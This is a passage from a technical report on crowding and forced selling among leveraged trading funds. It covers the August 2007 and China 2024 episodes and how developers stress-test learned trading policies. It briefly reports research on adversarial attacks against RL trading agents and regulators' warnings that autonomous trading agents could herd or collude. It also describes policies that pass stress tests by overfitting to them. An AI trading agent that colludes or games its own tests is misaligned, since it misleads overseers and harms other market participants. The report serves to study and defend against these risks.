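For the ten funds, f is 0.05 at a leverage of 2, 0.5 at 5 and 1.4 at 8. When f is above 1, the sales grow until the funds have sold much of what they held. The ratio f rises roughly with the square of leverage but in proportion to the number of funds, so doubling every fund's leverage does more damage than doubling the number of funds.

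The calculation assumes that all ten funds restore their leverage at once and that no outside investor buys the falling shares. In real markets outside buyers usually appear, but they may take days. A fund with short positions can also spread losses, because it has to buy back what it sold short, which raises those prices for everyone else who is short.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily while the wider stock market was calm. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, tried to explain the losses without access to any fund's books. They simulated a simple strategy, similar to those the funds used, on daily US share prices.

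Each day the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts the ones that did better, in equal dollar amounts. It profits when prices bounce back and loses when yesterday's moves continue, as they do while a large investor gradually sells a portfolio. Its losses are therefore a good sign of forced selling.

Before trading costs, the strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 but only 0.15% in 2006. Over those years, large amounts of money had gone into funds of this kind. Khandani and Lo reasoned that managers had borrowed more to keep their returns up, and calculated that by 2006 a fund would have needed leverage of about 8 to match the 1998 returns. They inferred this figure from the strategy's returns, so actual funds may have borrowed more or less.

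| Date | Return at a leverage of 2 | Return at a leverage of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday and fell by 2.95% on Thursday. At a leverage of 2, the strategy's daily standard deviation in 2006 was 0.52%, so the three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". These numbers are so large mainly because the funds had estimated volatility from years without a forced sale of this size.

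Khandani and Lo think the first seller was a large fund or a bank's trading desk. It had probably lost money on mortgage credit in July and needed cash, and shares were easier to sell than mortgage bonds. Closing its positions pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned and pushed up the prices of shares they had shorted. Those funds then hit their own loss limits, or their lenders' limits, and closed positions as well.

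The funds held similar portfolios because their managers had searched the same price history and found the same patterns, such as cheap shares outperforming expensive ones. Many also built their portfolios with the same commercial risk models. The simulated losses were largest among small and medium-sized companies, where such strategies had been profitable and trading volume was high enough for a large fund.

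Khandani and Lo call their account tentative, and all of the evidence is indirect. The best support for it is the rebound, because there would have been no reason for prices to recover on the Friday if the strategy had stopped working. In a follow-up using transactions data, also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) put the start earlier. Their simulations suggest a short burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of Monday 6 August. From 8 August, market makers also temporarily withdrew capital, so each sale moved prices further.

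### Why cutting positions made the week worse

Suppose a fund starts the Tuesday with $100 million of equity and $800 million of long and short positions, and earns the returns in the table. Its result for the week depends on what it does each evening. The figures below assume it can trade at closing prices for free.

| What the fund does | Equity on Thursday evening | Equity on Friday evening |
|---|---|---|
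| Keeps $800 million of positions throughout | $72.6 million | $96.3 million |
| Restores a leverage of 8 every evening | $74.9 million | $92.6 million |
| Halves its leverage on Wednesday evening | $79.7 million | $89.2 million |
| Halves its leverage on Thursday evening | $74.9 million | $83.8 million |
| Closes everything on Thursday evening | $74.9 million | $74.9 million |

The fund that kept its positions lost under 4%, while the one that closed them on the Thursday lost 25%. Returning to the original leverage each evening was also costly, because by Friday that fund had only about $600 million of positions to benefit from the rebound. Real funds that cut their positions would have lost more than the table shows, because their own sales moved prices. Khandani and Lo describe the decision to cut as "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

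But nobody knew on Thursday evening that Friday would bring a rebound. If Friday had been another day like Thursday, the fund that held on would have ended with $61 million, compared with $75 million for the fund that had closed everything. Holding on also depended on the lender. By Thursday evening, the leverage of the fund that held on had risen from 8 to 11, so its equity was about 9% of its positions. With a maintenance margin of 10%, its lender could have forced a sale just before prices recovered, whereas funds that had borrowed less to begin with could wait.

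### China, February 2024

Chinese quantitative funds went through a similar unwinding in early 2024, in the shares of very small companies. Many of the most exposed products were direct market access (DMA) products. The manager put up some money, often the firm's own, and a broker financed the rest through a swap, a contract that passes a portfolio's gains and losses to the fund. A product could hold shares worth up to four times its equity. It hedged them by shorting futures on an index such as the CSI 1000, which tracks fairly small Chinese companies. Counting both the shares and the futures, its leverage could reach 8.

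The managers called these products market-neutral, but the futures did not fully hedge the shares. Many of the shares belonged to companies even smaller than those in the index, because tiny companies had done very well in the preceding years. Suppose such a product has 100 yuan of equity, 400 yuan of tiny-company shares and a short position of 400 yuan in the futures. If the shares fall by 20% and the futures by 10%, it loses 80 yuan on the shares and gains 40 yuan on the futures, a net loss of 40% of its equity. To return to the original ratios, it must sell 80 yuan of shares and buy back 120 yuan of futures. The share sale pushes tiny companies' prices down and the futures purchase pushes the index up, so every other fund with the same trade loses on both positions.

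By 5 February 2024 the CSI 1000 had fallen by about a quarter since the start of the year, and shares of tiny companies then did even worse. State-owned investors bought exchange-traded funds to support the market, first funds holding large companies, then funds tracking indices of mid-sized and smaller ones. This helped ordinary shareholders but temporarily hurt the leveraged funds, because their short futures positions lost money before their own shares recovered.

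The authorities responded by restricting leverage and fast selling. The securities regulator pressed firms to shrink the DMA business, and at the end of February it said DMA products accounted for only about 3% of daily trading. On 20 February the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges barred accounts run by Lingjun, a large quantitative manager, from trading for three days, after Lingjun sold 2.57 billion yuan of shares (about $360 million) within the first minute of trading the day before. New rules on automated trading took effect that October, adding reporting duties and closer supervision of high-frequency traders.

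The role of machine learning in these losses is hard to establish. Several of China's largest quantitative managers use it to forecast share prices, including High-Flyer, the firm behind the DeepSeek models. Similar forecasts could have led many funds to the same tiny companies, but so could a simple rule that favours small firms. People chose the leverage when they designed the products, and there is no public evidence that a reinforcement learning policy set the size of these positions. The funds are private, and no complete record exists of which ones sold first or how much they lost in total.

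### Government bonds in 2026

The danger has since appeared in government bonds. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), a small number of hedge funds use a lot of leverage to make similar trades in many countries' bond markets. When war in the Middle East drove up yields in the spring, these funds cut their positions and amplified the moves in UK government bonds (gilts).

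In the autumn the pressure shifted to France. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites market intelligence that hedge funds' deleveraging contributed to the rise in French yields. The effect on other markets, including gilts, was limited. Factors such as political uncertainty in France also pushed bond prices down, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from forced selling. As in August 2007, funds reduced the same trades together, but on a much smaller scale.

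### Why a policy's backtest can't contain the crowd

A backtest replays prices that other people's trades produced. If today's crowd of funds didn't exist when the prices were recorded, its forced sales are not in the data. For example, Khandani and Lo backtested their strategy through August and September 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed after heavy losses on bonds, and found that the turmoil had almost no effect on it. A developer running the same test in 2006 would have concluded that the strategy could withstand a major hedge fund failure. That was true in 1998, when less money followed such strategies and the funds apparently borrowed less.

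Adding market impact to the simulator helps only a little, because a simulator for one policy usually counts only that policy's own trades, as in the "one fund alone" column of the first table. At a leverage of 8, a developer who modelled the fund's own sales perfectly would predict a loss of 18%, but the fund would lose 74% if nine other funds held the same shares.

Low volatility before such an event also encourages larger bets. While money is still flowing into a trade, prices move smoothly in its favour, which keeps measured volatility low. Under the growth formula, halving volatility quadruples the best leverage if the expected return stays the same. A policy trained on those years to maximise log growth would learn to hold its largest positions when the trade is most crowded.

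The policies in the studies described so far also can't react to crowding they don't observe. Their inputs are prices, indicators and sometimes the policy's own account, but never other funds' holdings or debts. A developer can still look for indirect signs. The average return of the 2007 strategy had dropped by about three quarters in eight years while assets in the sector grew. A falling return on an unchanged strategy suggests that other funds may have found it, so it is a poor reason to borrow more.

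Whether separately trained policies would crowd into the same positions is an open question. Lin and colleagues' 100 agents had the same design and data but very different results, so at least some of their holdings must have differed. However, in the crypto futures tests by Qin and colleagues, two different algorithms appear to have settled on the same constant bet on BNB. Rewards that are linear in profit make such overlap more likely, because they push policies to the position limit.

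### Asking fifty firms what they would do

An ordinary stress test starts with a fixed fall in prices and estimates what one firm would lose. A system-wide test also estimates what each firm would then sell and how those sales would affect prices. The Bank of England ran its first test of this kind, the system-wide exploratory scenario, in 2023 and 2024. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses.

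The Bank gave the firms a hypothetical ten-day shock in which interest rates rose sharply and other asset prices fell. In the first round, each firm calculated its losses and margin calls and reported what it would buy, sell or borrow. The Bank then adjusted the scenario to reflect the combined effect of these actions, and the firms responded to the new conditions in a second round.

The results, published in November 2024, showed that the firms' combined actions would amplify the shock. Some firms were counting on loans that others didn't plan to make. Hedge funds, for example, expected to keep borrowing against gilts, but some banks said they would not lend more. Each plan was sensible by itself, and the mismatch appeared only when the Bank compared them. The sterling corporate bond market came under severe strain because many firms wanted to sell and few wanted to buy. The gilt market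 held up better, partly because pension-related funds had built larger buffers after being forced to sell gilts in 2022.

This exercise directly tests the mechanism behind August 2007, but it records only what managers say they would do. A manager who plans to hold may sell after a few days of real losses. A firm using a learned policy could in principle get a more exact answer by running the policy on the scenario and recording its trades. But the scenario would have to supply every input the policy uses, and its prices would be unlike any in the policy's training data.

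The Bank of England's second system-wide exercise is under way and covers private markets, where funds lend to and invest in companies outside the stock exchange. It includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but not AI systems that trade. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Bloomberg story from October, reports that the exercise is due to end in 2027. The Bank had not chosen the subject of the next scenario, but turmoil caused by AI was one option, and officials' concerns included herding by trading agents.

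### Simulated markets of AI agents

The Bank of England has also begun to simulate trading agents. In April 2026 it told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was running scenario analysis and simulations of AI risks, rejecting the committee's charge of a "wait-and-see" approach. The tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

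The main experiment is Project Logos, which the Bank runs with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. Researchers observe agents built on large language models as they manage portfolios in an artificial market, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, is also involved in the work on simulation methods. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), published on 27 November, describes work still in progress and gives no findings.

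The first results may apply better to some agents than to others. Two language-model agents may act alike because the same company trained the underlying model, or because their users wrote similar instructions. When reinforcement learning policies act alike, the more likely cause is that they were trained on the same price history with the same reward. An experiment on language-model agents could therefore fail to detect crowding among reinforcement learning policies.

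Live trading gives some hints about whether language models take similar positions. The models in the first Alpha Arena contest did not all take the same side. Sizing was more uniform in the fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, where the typical leverage setting was the same for calm and volatile coins. If agents all borrow up to the same point, even those that disagree about direction can be forced out in the same volatile period, the long positions as prices fall and the short ones on the rebound.

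### Stopping the whole market

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the idea of market-wide halts in her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond to the same trigger in the same way, they could make a stressed market more volatile.

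Breeden suggested that the simulation work could examine several remedies, including building public policy goals into the agents' objectives and adding a safeguard like a circuit breaker or kill switch. Unlike the switches that a firm installs to stop its own policy, this safeguard would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden presented it as a question to explore, and the Bank has not proposed a rule.

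Stock exchanges already have market-wide halts, and their record suggests two problems. The first is that the trigger depends on the overall index. American exchanges now pause all trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day. In August 2007 the index rose on two of the three worst days for the quantitative funds and fell by less than 3% on the other, so a 7% rule would not have halted trading on any of them. A useful trigger would have to detect many funds selling the same holdings, which requires data on positions that exchanges may not have.

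The second problem is that traders anticipate a halt. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, and the regulator suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt locked them in. A trading policy could learn to do the same if its simulator included the rule.

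A trading halt also leaves a fund's debts in place, so a fund with a leverage of 11 when trading stops still has it when trading resumes. The pause gives managers time to find new capital and buyers time to notice low prices. That might have helped in 2007, when prices recovered within a day of the last losses, but it would do little for a fund whose positions had been overvalued.

### How large the risk from AI agents is now

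The Bank of England's warnings are about a future in which agents control much more money. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding as a possible risk to watch.

Hall had raised concerns about learned trading systems earlier, in a 2024 speech quoted in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. He worried that algorithms based on deep learning could make markets "more brittle and highly correlated". Those that study order flow might learn to amplify shocks because doing so is profitable. In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify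 market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). These are arguments about what such systems might learn, and no market crash has yet been traced to the systems themselves.

That month, the committee judged that agents still had a limited role in systemically important parts of finance. Business Quarter reports that in the full survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's market regulator, 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within defined limits. Only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers every kind of financial work, so the share using such agents to trade with borrowed money is probably smaller still.

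Autonomy is only one factor, however. The feedback ratio depends on leverage, the amount of money in the same positions and how easily the market absorbs sales, whether a person, a fixed rule or a neural network chose the positions. The Bank was already worried about these conditions. In July it reported a significant rise in hedge funds' leverage in equity markets, and in November it still considered their leverage high by historical standards. A learned policy that started trading with borrowed money in late 2026 would have joined markets where a fall in prices could already force others to sell.

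## Stress-testing one policy with past, invented and searched scenarios

Before a policy trades with borrowed money, its developer can run a stress test, which calculates or simulates the account's loss under conditions far worse than usual, such as a severe market fall. The developer can take these conditions from past crashes, generate them with a statistical model, or use a program to search for ones in which the policy fails.

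The policy in this example trained on the lucky decade described earlier, in which a share index beat the interest rate by 9% a year. It holds the index at a leverage of 3.5, so an account with $100,000 of equity controls $350,000 of the index. It trades index futures because the margin rules for ordinary American share accounts don't allow that much borrowing.

### Past crashes

The simplest test applies a past fall to the account's current position. On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by 20.5%, which at a leverage of 3.5 would cost about 72% of the equity and leave $28,250. The 12% fall on 16 March 2020 would cost 42%. Either fall would also leave the account more fragile, because its leverage would rise to nearly 10 after the 1987 fall and to 5.3 after the 2020 one.

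The result also depends on which price the test uses. The main S&P 500 futures contract fell by almost 29% on that day in 1987, much more than the index. The account in the example holds futures, so a repeat of that day would wipe it out.

This kind of shock assumes a fixed position, but a learned policy trades, so the developer also needs a replay. A replay feeds the policy the recorded prices day by day, lets it trade, and checks the account's margin after each step. Between 19 February and 23 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 34%. An account that started at the peak with leverage of 3.5 and never traded would have lost all its equity by 16 March. A policy that restored leverage to 3.5 at every close would have sold as prices fell, leaving the account with about 17% of its starting equity.

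A policy that takes volatility as an input may react much more strongly. Suppose it sets its leverage by dividing 9% by the square of recent volatility. In the three trading days before the 1987 crash, the index fell by 10%. If those days raised the policy's volatility estimate from 16% to 27%, it would have cut its leverage from 3.5 to 1.2 and lost 25% on the day of the crash instead of 72%. The reaction can also increase the loss. A policy trained in the 2010s, when most falls soon reversed, may have learned to buy after a fall, and would then enter the worst day with leverage above 3.5.

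The replay shows how the policy reacts when it has time to trade, while the shock shows how much it loses if prices move before it can. Since a learned policy's position changes from day to day, the developer should apply the shock to both its current position and the largest one it took in its backtest.

Replaying a past crash may be a poor test if the crash was in the training data, because the policy may have memorised it. The developer should train a copy without those months and replay the crash with that copy. Old crashes may also lack some of the policy's inputs. *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained to divide money between shares and government bonds. One of its inputs is the VIX, an index of expected volatility whose record starts in 1990, so replaying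 the 1987 crash for that agent would require making up the missing values.

Recorded prices also don't respond to the policy's own orders, and they don't reflect forced sales by other funds that hold the same positions today. System-wide tests try to estimate those sales.

Most importantly, a replay can't include an unprecedented event. Before the October 1987 crash, the S&P 500's worst one-day fall was about 13%, in 1929. A developer who tested the example account against the index's history on the Friday before the crash would have predicted a worst loss of 45%.

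### The smallest fall that wipes out the account

A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works backward to what could cause it. The example account, with 3.5 times leverage, loses all its equity after a price fall of 28.6% (100% / 3.5). By the liquidation formula, the exchange would close the position sooner, after a fall of 24.8% if the maintenance margin is 5%, or 20.6% if it is 10%.

The developer then has to judge how plausible such a fall is. The S&P 500 has never fallen 28.6% in one day in records that start in 1928, although its futures did in 1987. A fall of that size is much more likely over several weeks, as in 2020, when it took 18 trading days. The danger to the account therefore depends on how quickly the policy cuts its position, which a replay can measure.

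With several assets, many combinations of moves would wipe out the account, and the developer wants the most likely one. Let w be the list of positions as multiples of equity, and Σ the covariance matrix, which holds the assets' volatilities and correlations. If returns are normally distributed around zero, the most likely fatal scenario is

r = −Σw / (wᵀΣw)

and it lies 1/√(wᵀΣw) standard deviations from zero.

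Suppose an account is long AI infrastructure companies at twice its equity and short software companies at twice its equity. Each group has a volatility of 20% a year, and their correlation is 0.8. The most likely scenario that wipes out the account is a 25% fall in the infrastructure shares together with a 25% rise in the software shares. This is four standard deviations away over a year, so it looks remote. If the correlation drops to zero, it is only 1.8 standard deviations away. The developer should therefore repeat the test with correlations much worse than the estimated ones.

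### Resampling past returns

A block bootstrap builds new price histories out of pieces of the old one:

1. Choose a block length, such as 20 trading days.
2. Pick a random day in the record and copy the returns of that day and the next 19, for all assets and inputs together.
3. Pick more blocks and join them until they cover a year.
4. Run the policy on the result, and repeat the process thousands of times.

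Copying whole blocks keeps turbulent days next to each other, as they are in real markets. Drawing single days instead would scatter the days of a crash across the year, and they would do less damage.

A crash that happened once in ten years of data appears in roughly one in ten of the resampled years, and a few contain it twice. Some paths are therefore harsher than any period in the record, but no single day can be worse than the worst recorded day. If the worst recorded fall was 12%, the example account never loses more than 42% in a day, however many paths the developer generates.

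The resampled paths also have the same average return as the original data. On paths built from the lucky decade, the index still beats the interest rate by 9% a year, so a leverage of 3.5 still looks ideal and the test repeats the policy's mistake. The developer can check for this by lowering the index's average return. Subtracting all nine percentage points, as in the no-profit market test for hedging policies, makes the account shrink by about 16% a year.

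Karzanov and colleagues used a circular version of the method, in which a block that reaches the end of the record continues from the start of the record. They trained on these paths, and their agent could not borrow. In their full setup, with gradually rising trading costs and a new reward, the agent did worse on the training data and better on new data. They think the artificial paths stopped it from memorising a single price history. A developer who trains this way needs other data for the final test, because the policy has already been trained on every day in the resampled paths.

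### Fat tails and jumps

A developer can simulate a fall larger than any on record by drawing returns from a probability distribution. The result depends largely on which distribution is used. The table compares the normal distribution with a fat-tailed one, the Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, both with a daily volatility of 1%, or 16% a year.

| One-day fall | Loss at a leverage of 3.5 | Normal distribution | Student-t distribution |
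|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.5% | once in 14,000 years | once in 2.4 years |
| 12% | 42% | practically never | once in 32 years |
| 20.5% | 72% | practically never | once in 160 years |
| 28.6% | 100% | practically never | once in 440 years |

In 10,000 simulated years, the fat-tailed model would produce about 23 days that wipe out the account, and the normal model would produce none. Many simulators also let volatility vary over time, because independent draws from either distribution don't produce long turbulent periods.

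A jump model adds rare, sudden moves to otherwise ordinary days. Suppose a jump comes once every ten years on average, and jumps average −15% with a standard deviation of five points. A jump large enough to wipe out the account then occurs about once in 3,000 years. If the average jump is −20%, such a jump occurs about once in 230 years. The developer has only a handful of past jumps to help choose between those averages, so it is better to report both results.

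### A trading agent in 120 synthetic markets

Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, tested an agent in 120 synthetic markets. Volatility ranged from calm to crisis levels, and returns were normal, fat-tailed, with jumps, or fat-tailed with jumps. The agent used no reinforcement learning. It followed fixed rules based mainly on price momentum and news signals, with a cap on each position. In each market, Xue compared the agent with buying and holding the same assets, applying trading costs and order delays to both.

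| Markets | Agent's return minus buy-and-hold | Share of markets where the agent earned more | Reduction in maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 15.3 points | 84% | 24.3 points |
| 30 with crisis volatility | 4.9 points | 60% | 19.9 points |

In the crisis markets, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in return runs from −4.6 to 14.4 points, so the agent had no clear advantage in return. Its drawdown was significantly smaller in both rows. Removing the position caps raised the average return by 4.5 points and worsened the drawdown by only 1.5 points, so most of the protection came from the trading rules.

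Xue's standard synthetic market evidently produced trends that a momentum rule could exploit, a common weakness of synthetic markets, and the agent was built around such a rule. The agent had a Sharpe ratio of 7.7 there, far above what real funds achieve. A version that used only momentum returned 42.6%, compared with 5.3% for a version that used only news.

Xue also ran the agent on real prices for the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether from May 2021 to May 2026. It returned 13.6%, against 14.3% for buying and holding, and it earned less in three of four overlapping two-year periods. Its maximum drawdown was 36.6%, against 62.6% for buying and holding. The protection against drawdowns carried over to real prices, but the extra return did not. Even the smaller drawdown would wipe out an account that held the agent's portfolio from its peak at a leverage of 3.5.

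Assumptions about trading had the largest effect in the real-price test. When Xue assumed almost perfect execution of every order, the same agent returned 96.5% instead of 13.6%. Xue presents the results as diagnostics, not as evidence that the agent is profitable, and leaves a comparison with deep reinforcement learning policies to future work.

### Generated order flow

Most synthetic markets produce prices that don't respond to the policy's trades. A generative market model can avoid this by producing the orders behind the prices. Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *TradeFM*, trained such a model at J.P. Morgan on more than 10 billion tokens of trading data, covering over 9,000 US shares. The model predicts the next order or cancellation, much as a language model predicts the next word. A simulated exchange then matches the order with others, updates the price and feeds the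 new state back to the model. A policy trading in this market would change the price that the model responds to, so the test could include price impact.

The generated returns had fat tails and clustered volatility, like real returns. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of real and generated returns, where 0 is a perfect match. The gap was 0.013 over ten-second intervals, compared with 0.039 for an established statistical model. Over two minutes, the gaps were 0.043 and 0.098, respectively. The match stayed about as good from January to September 2025, which was more volatile than the 2024 training period.

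TradeFM isn't ready to test the example policy, though. Each simulated run covered 1,024 events, which is two to five minutes of trading in a heavily traded share, so simulating a single day would take roughly 80 to 200 consecutive runs, over which small errors could build up. The training year, 2024, also had no crash, and the S&P 500's worst one-day fall was 3%. The model also groups the most extreme 1% of order sizes, and the most extreme prices at each end, into special categories, so it has little information about how extreme those orders were. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues list stress testing as future work.

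### Fuzzing

The tests so far run scenarios that the developer chose or drew at random. Fuzzing, which comes from software testing, instead keeps altering scenarios and concentrates on those that bring the program closer to failure. For the example policy, it could work as follows:

1. Collect starting scenarios, each with 60 days of past prices for the policy's inputs, 20 further days to trade, and an opening account balance.
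2. Run the policy on each scenario and record how close the account came to liquidation.
3. Choose a scenario, favouring those with narrow escapes, and change it slightly. The program might enlarge one day's fall, swap two days, or delay an order.
4. Discard the result if it is too implausible, for example if a day's fall exceeds a limit.
5. Run the policy again. Save the scenario as a failure if the exchange liquidates the account, and return it to the pool if the account came closer to liquidation than before.
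6. Repeat until time runs out, then sort the failures into groups with similar causes.

A simulator without margin calls, like Habibnia and Soltanzadeh's, would never record a liquidation in step 5, however long the search ran.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares five fuzzing tools with plain random testing. The tasks, none of which involved trading, were driving a small car up a hill, walking a two-legged robot over rough ground, and driving a car in simulated traffic. Each tool had 12 hours per task. The table gives the number of distinct failures found by random testing and by MDPFuzz, the most productive tool.

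| Task | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 5,731 | 5,861 |
| Walking robot | 8,026 | 11,945 |
| Driving in traffic | 157 | 291 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks because it spends no time choosing what to try next. Guidance helped more in the complex driving task, although the number of failures MDPFuzz found varied widely between repeated runs. Those failures also fell into only two groups, while another tool's fell into about ten. The tools found failures from almost entirely different starting scenarios, so a policy that survives one tool may fail under another.

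Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, more reliable agent succeeded in the same scenario, which rules out impossible tasks. This check doesn't transfer well to trading. A policy that holds only cash survives every crash, so every failure would count, including one caused by a 90% fall in a day. The developer of a trading policy has to set plausibility limits instead, and the test results depend on those limits.

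Good policies fail rarely, which makes their failures hard to find. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) tested agents that failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random scenarios. Its method starts with the scenarios that should be hardest, then spreads its tests evenly over the rest. To find the first failure of an agent that balances a pole on a cart, the method needed 63 tests on average, compared with 492 for random testing and 2,341 for MDPFuzz. MDPFuzz uses the agent's reward to guide its search for failures, but every successful attempt at this task earns the same reward, so the reward can't guide the search. In the car-on-a-hill task, where rewards are lower near the failures, MDPFuzz needed 96 tests and the new method needed 444.

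These results also come only from control tasks, but they suggest how to search for scenarios in which a trading policy fails. Final profit may be a poor guide for the search, since an account that narrowly escaped liquidation can still end the month ahead. The smallest margin during the run is likely to be a better one. The hardest starting points are the days when the policy has its highest leverage, usually after a long calm period, and these are easy to identify.

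A developer can also find faults without simulating a crash. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool that supports several kinds of test, including metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output and checks that it does. For instance, an agent that lands a spacecraft should use more thrust when gravity increases. For the example policy in this report, doubling the volatility in its inputs should cut its leverage to about a quarter, from 3.5 to 0.9, and multiplying every past price by ten should leave its leverage unchanged. The language-model agents that Barton and colleagues studied would have failed the volatility check.

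### Searching with an adversary

Fuzzing makes many small changes and keeps the useful ones. An adversarial search trains a second program, the adversary, to find the most damaging change. The developer freezes the policy and decides what the adversary may alter and by how much. The adversary earns a reward whenever the policy loses money, and training continues until the losses stop growing.

A small change in an input can greatly increase a leveraged policy's losses. If the example policy sets its leverage from measured volatility, an adversary that lowers the measurement from 16% to 14% raises the leverage from 3.5 to 4.6. A 21.8% fall would then wipe out the account, and a repeat of the index's 1987 fall would cost 94% of the equity instead of 72%.

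Researchers have tried this approach on financial policies. As described earlier, He and colleagues attacked option-hedging policies by shifting the simulated price paths. In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) let their adversary influence the victim agent only by placing orders in the same simulated share market. The adversary saw the state of the market and the victim's decisions, but not the victim's code or training method. Its reward combined its own wealth with how far its trades changed the victim's decisions.

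Ataiefard and Hemmati trained the adversary on four days of data and tested it against three trading agents. On average over three market configurations, it cut a basic agent's profit by 139%, turning it into a loss. It cut the profit of an agent that combined three algorithms by 94%, and that of a company's own trading software by 86%. Replaying old prices could not have revealed this weakness, because recorded prices include no trader who responds to the agent being tested.

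All of this happened in a simulator, and the adversary needed to know what its victim was doing. Ataiefard and Hemmati argue that many trading platforms make such decisions public. Hyperliquid does, for example, but most stock exchanges don't reveal who placed an order. Where positions are public, a leveraged policy is probably an easier target, because an attacker only has to push the price to the policy's liquidation threshold.

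An adversary can also control the market itself. In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate prices from economic indicators such as interest rates and inflation. An adversary then altered the indicators, within set limits, to minimise a trading agent's reward while the agent learned to trade under those changes. They report that the agent earned more than nine other methods, with less risk, on nine exchange-traded funds, and that it also did well during the pandemic crash. These results support adversarial training, but the adversary could create only markets that the price model was able to generate from what it had learned.

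An adversary may miss a weakness because it lacks the right controls. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) studies agents that quote buying and selling prices. In an earlier design, which the paper uses as a comparison, the adversary controls the price trend and two settings for how readily other traders accept the quotes. The paper extends this design to markets where trades trigger further trades and move the price. If the market model leaves out price impact, an adversary can't discover that a policy fails because its own trades move the price.

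An adversary can also be too weak to test anything. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), a trained adversary controlled volatility and the flow of orders, but one agent earned about 24% more in that market than in the fixed one. The paper suggests that the extra orders may have given the agent more chances to trade. Reporting only that the policy survived an adversary would make this test sound severe, although it was easier than normal conditions. Comparing the adversary's scenarios with random ones from the same range would reveal this.

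### Tuning a policy until it passes

Retraining a policy each time it fails a stress test can eventually produce a version that passes by luck. If each version independently has a 5% chance of passing a fixed set of scenarios by luck, the chance that at least one of 50 versions passes this way is 92%. This is the same selection problem as choosing the best of many backtests, and it can occur with past, invented or searched scenarios.

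Kang and colleagues measured a form of this with the walking robot by retraining the agent on the failures one tool had found, then running all the tools again. After retraining on failures from QDFuzz, the agent failed 41.5% less often when QDFuzz tested it, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more failures and random testing found 15.1% more. Retraining on failures from CureFuzz led random testing to find 47.8% more. Only SeqDivFuzz supplied failures that improved the agent under every test. It had found the fewest failures, and Kang and colleagues think the training helped because the tool discards scenarios that resemble each other.

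A trading policy can similarly pass a stress test by learning only the details of that test. If a developer keeps retraining the policy until the replay of 1987 looks safe, it may learn to sell after the index has fallen 10% in three days. It would then do well in the replay but still lose 72% if a crash of the same size came without warning.

To guard against this, a developer can keep some scenarios out of all training and tuning, count how many versions have faced each test, and use different search tools for the repairs and the final check. A shock to the policy's largest position is harder to overfit to than a replay, because the policy can improve its result only by holding a smaller position, not by recognising the scenario.

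## Risk limits inside and outside the policy

A developer whose policy fails a stress test can retrain it or limit what it may do. A limit can go into the reward during training, into a step that corrects each portfolio the policy proposes, or into a separate program that checks every order. These options differ mainly in how much they rely on the data that led to the policy's errors.

### Penalising risk in the reward

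Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning trains a policy on a measure of bad outcomes as well as on the average outcome. The usual measure is CVaR, which a designer can use as a penalty or as an upper limit. These two uses have very different effects once the policy can borrow.

In the lucky decade, the index beat the interest rate by 9% a year with a volatility of 16%. If its returns are normal, the average daily profit is 0.036% of the position, and the average loss on the worst 5% of days, the CVaR, is 2.04%. If the reward is the average profit minus λ times the CVaR, both terms grow in proportion to leverage, so no value of λ makes the policy prefer a moderate position. When λ is below about 0.0175, every extra dollar of exposure improves the reward and the policy goes to its position limit, and when λ is above that, the policy holds nothing.

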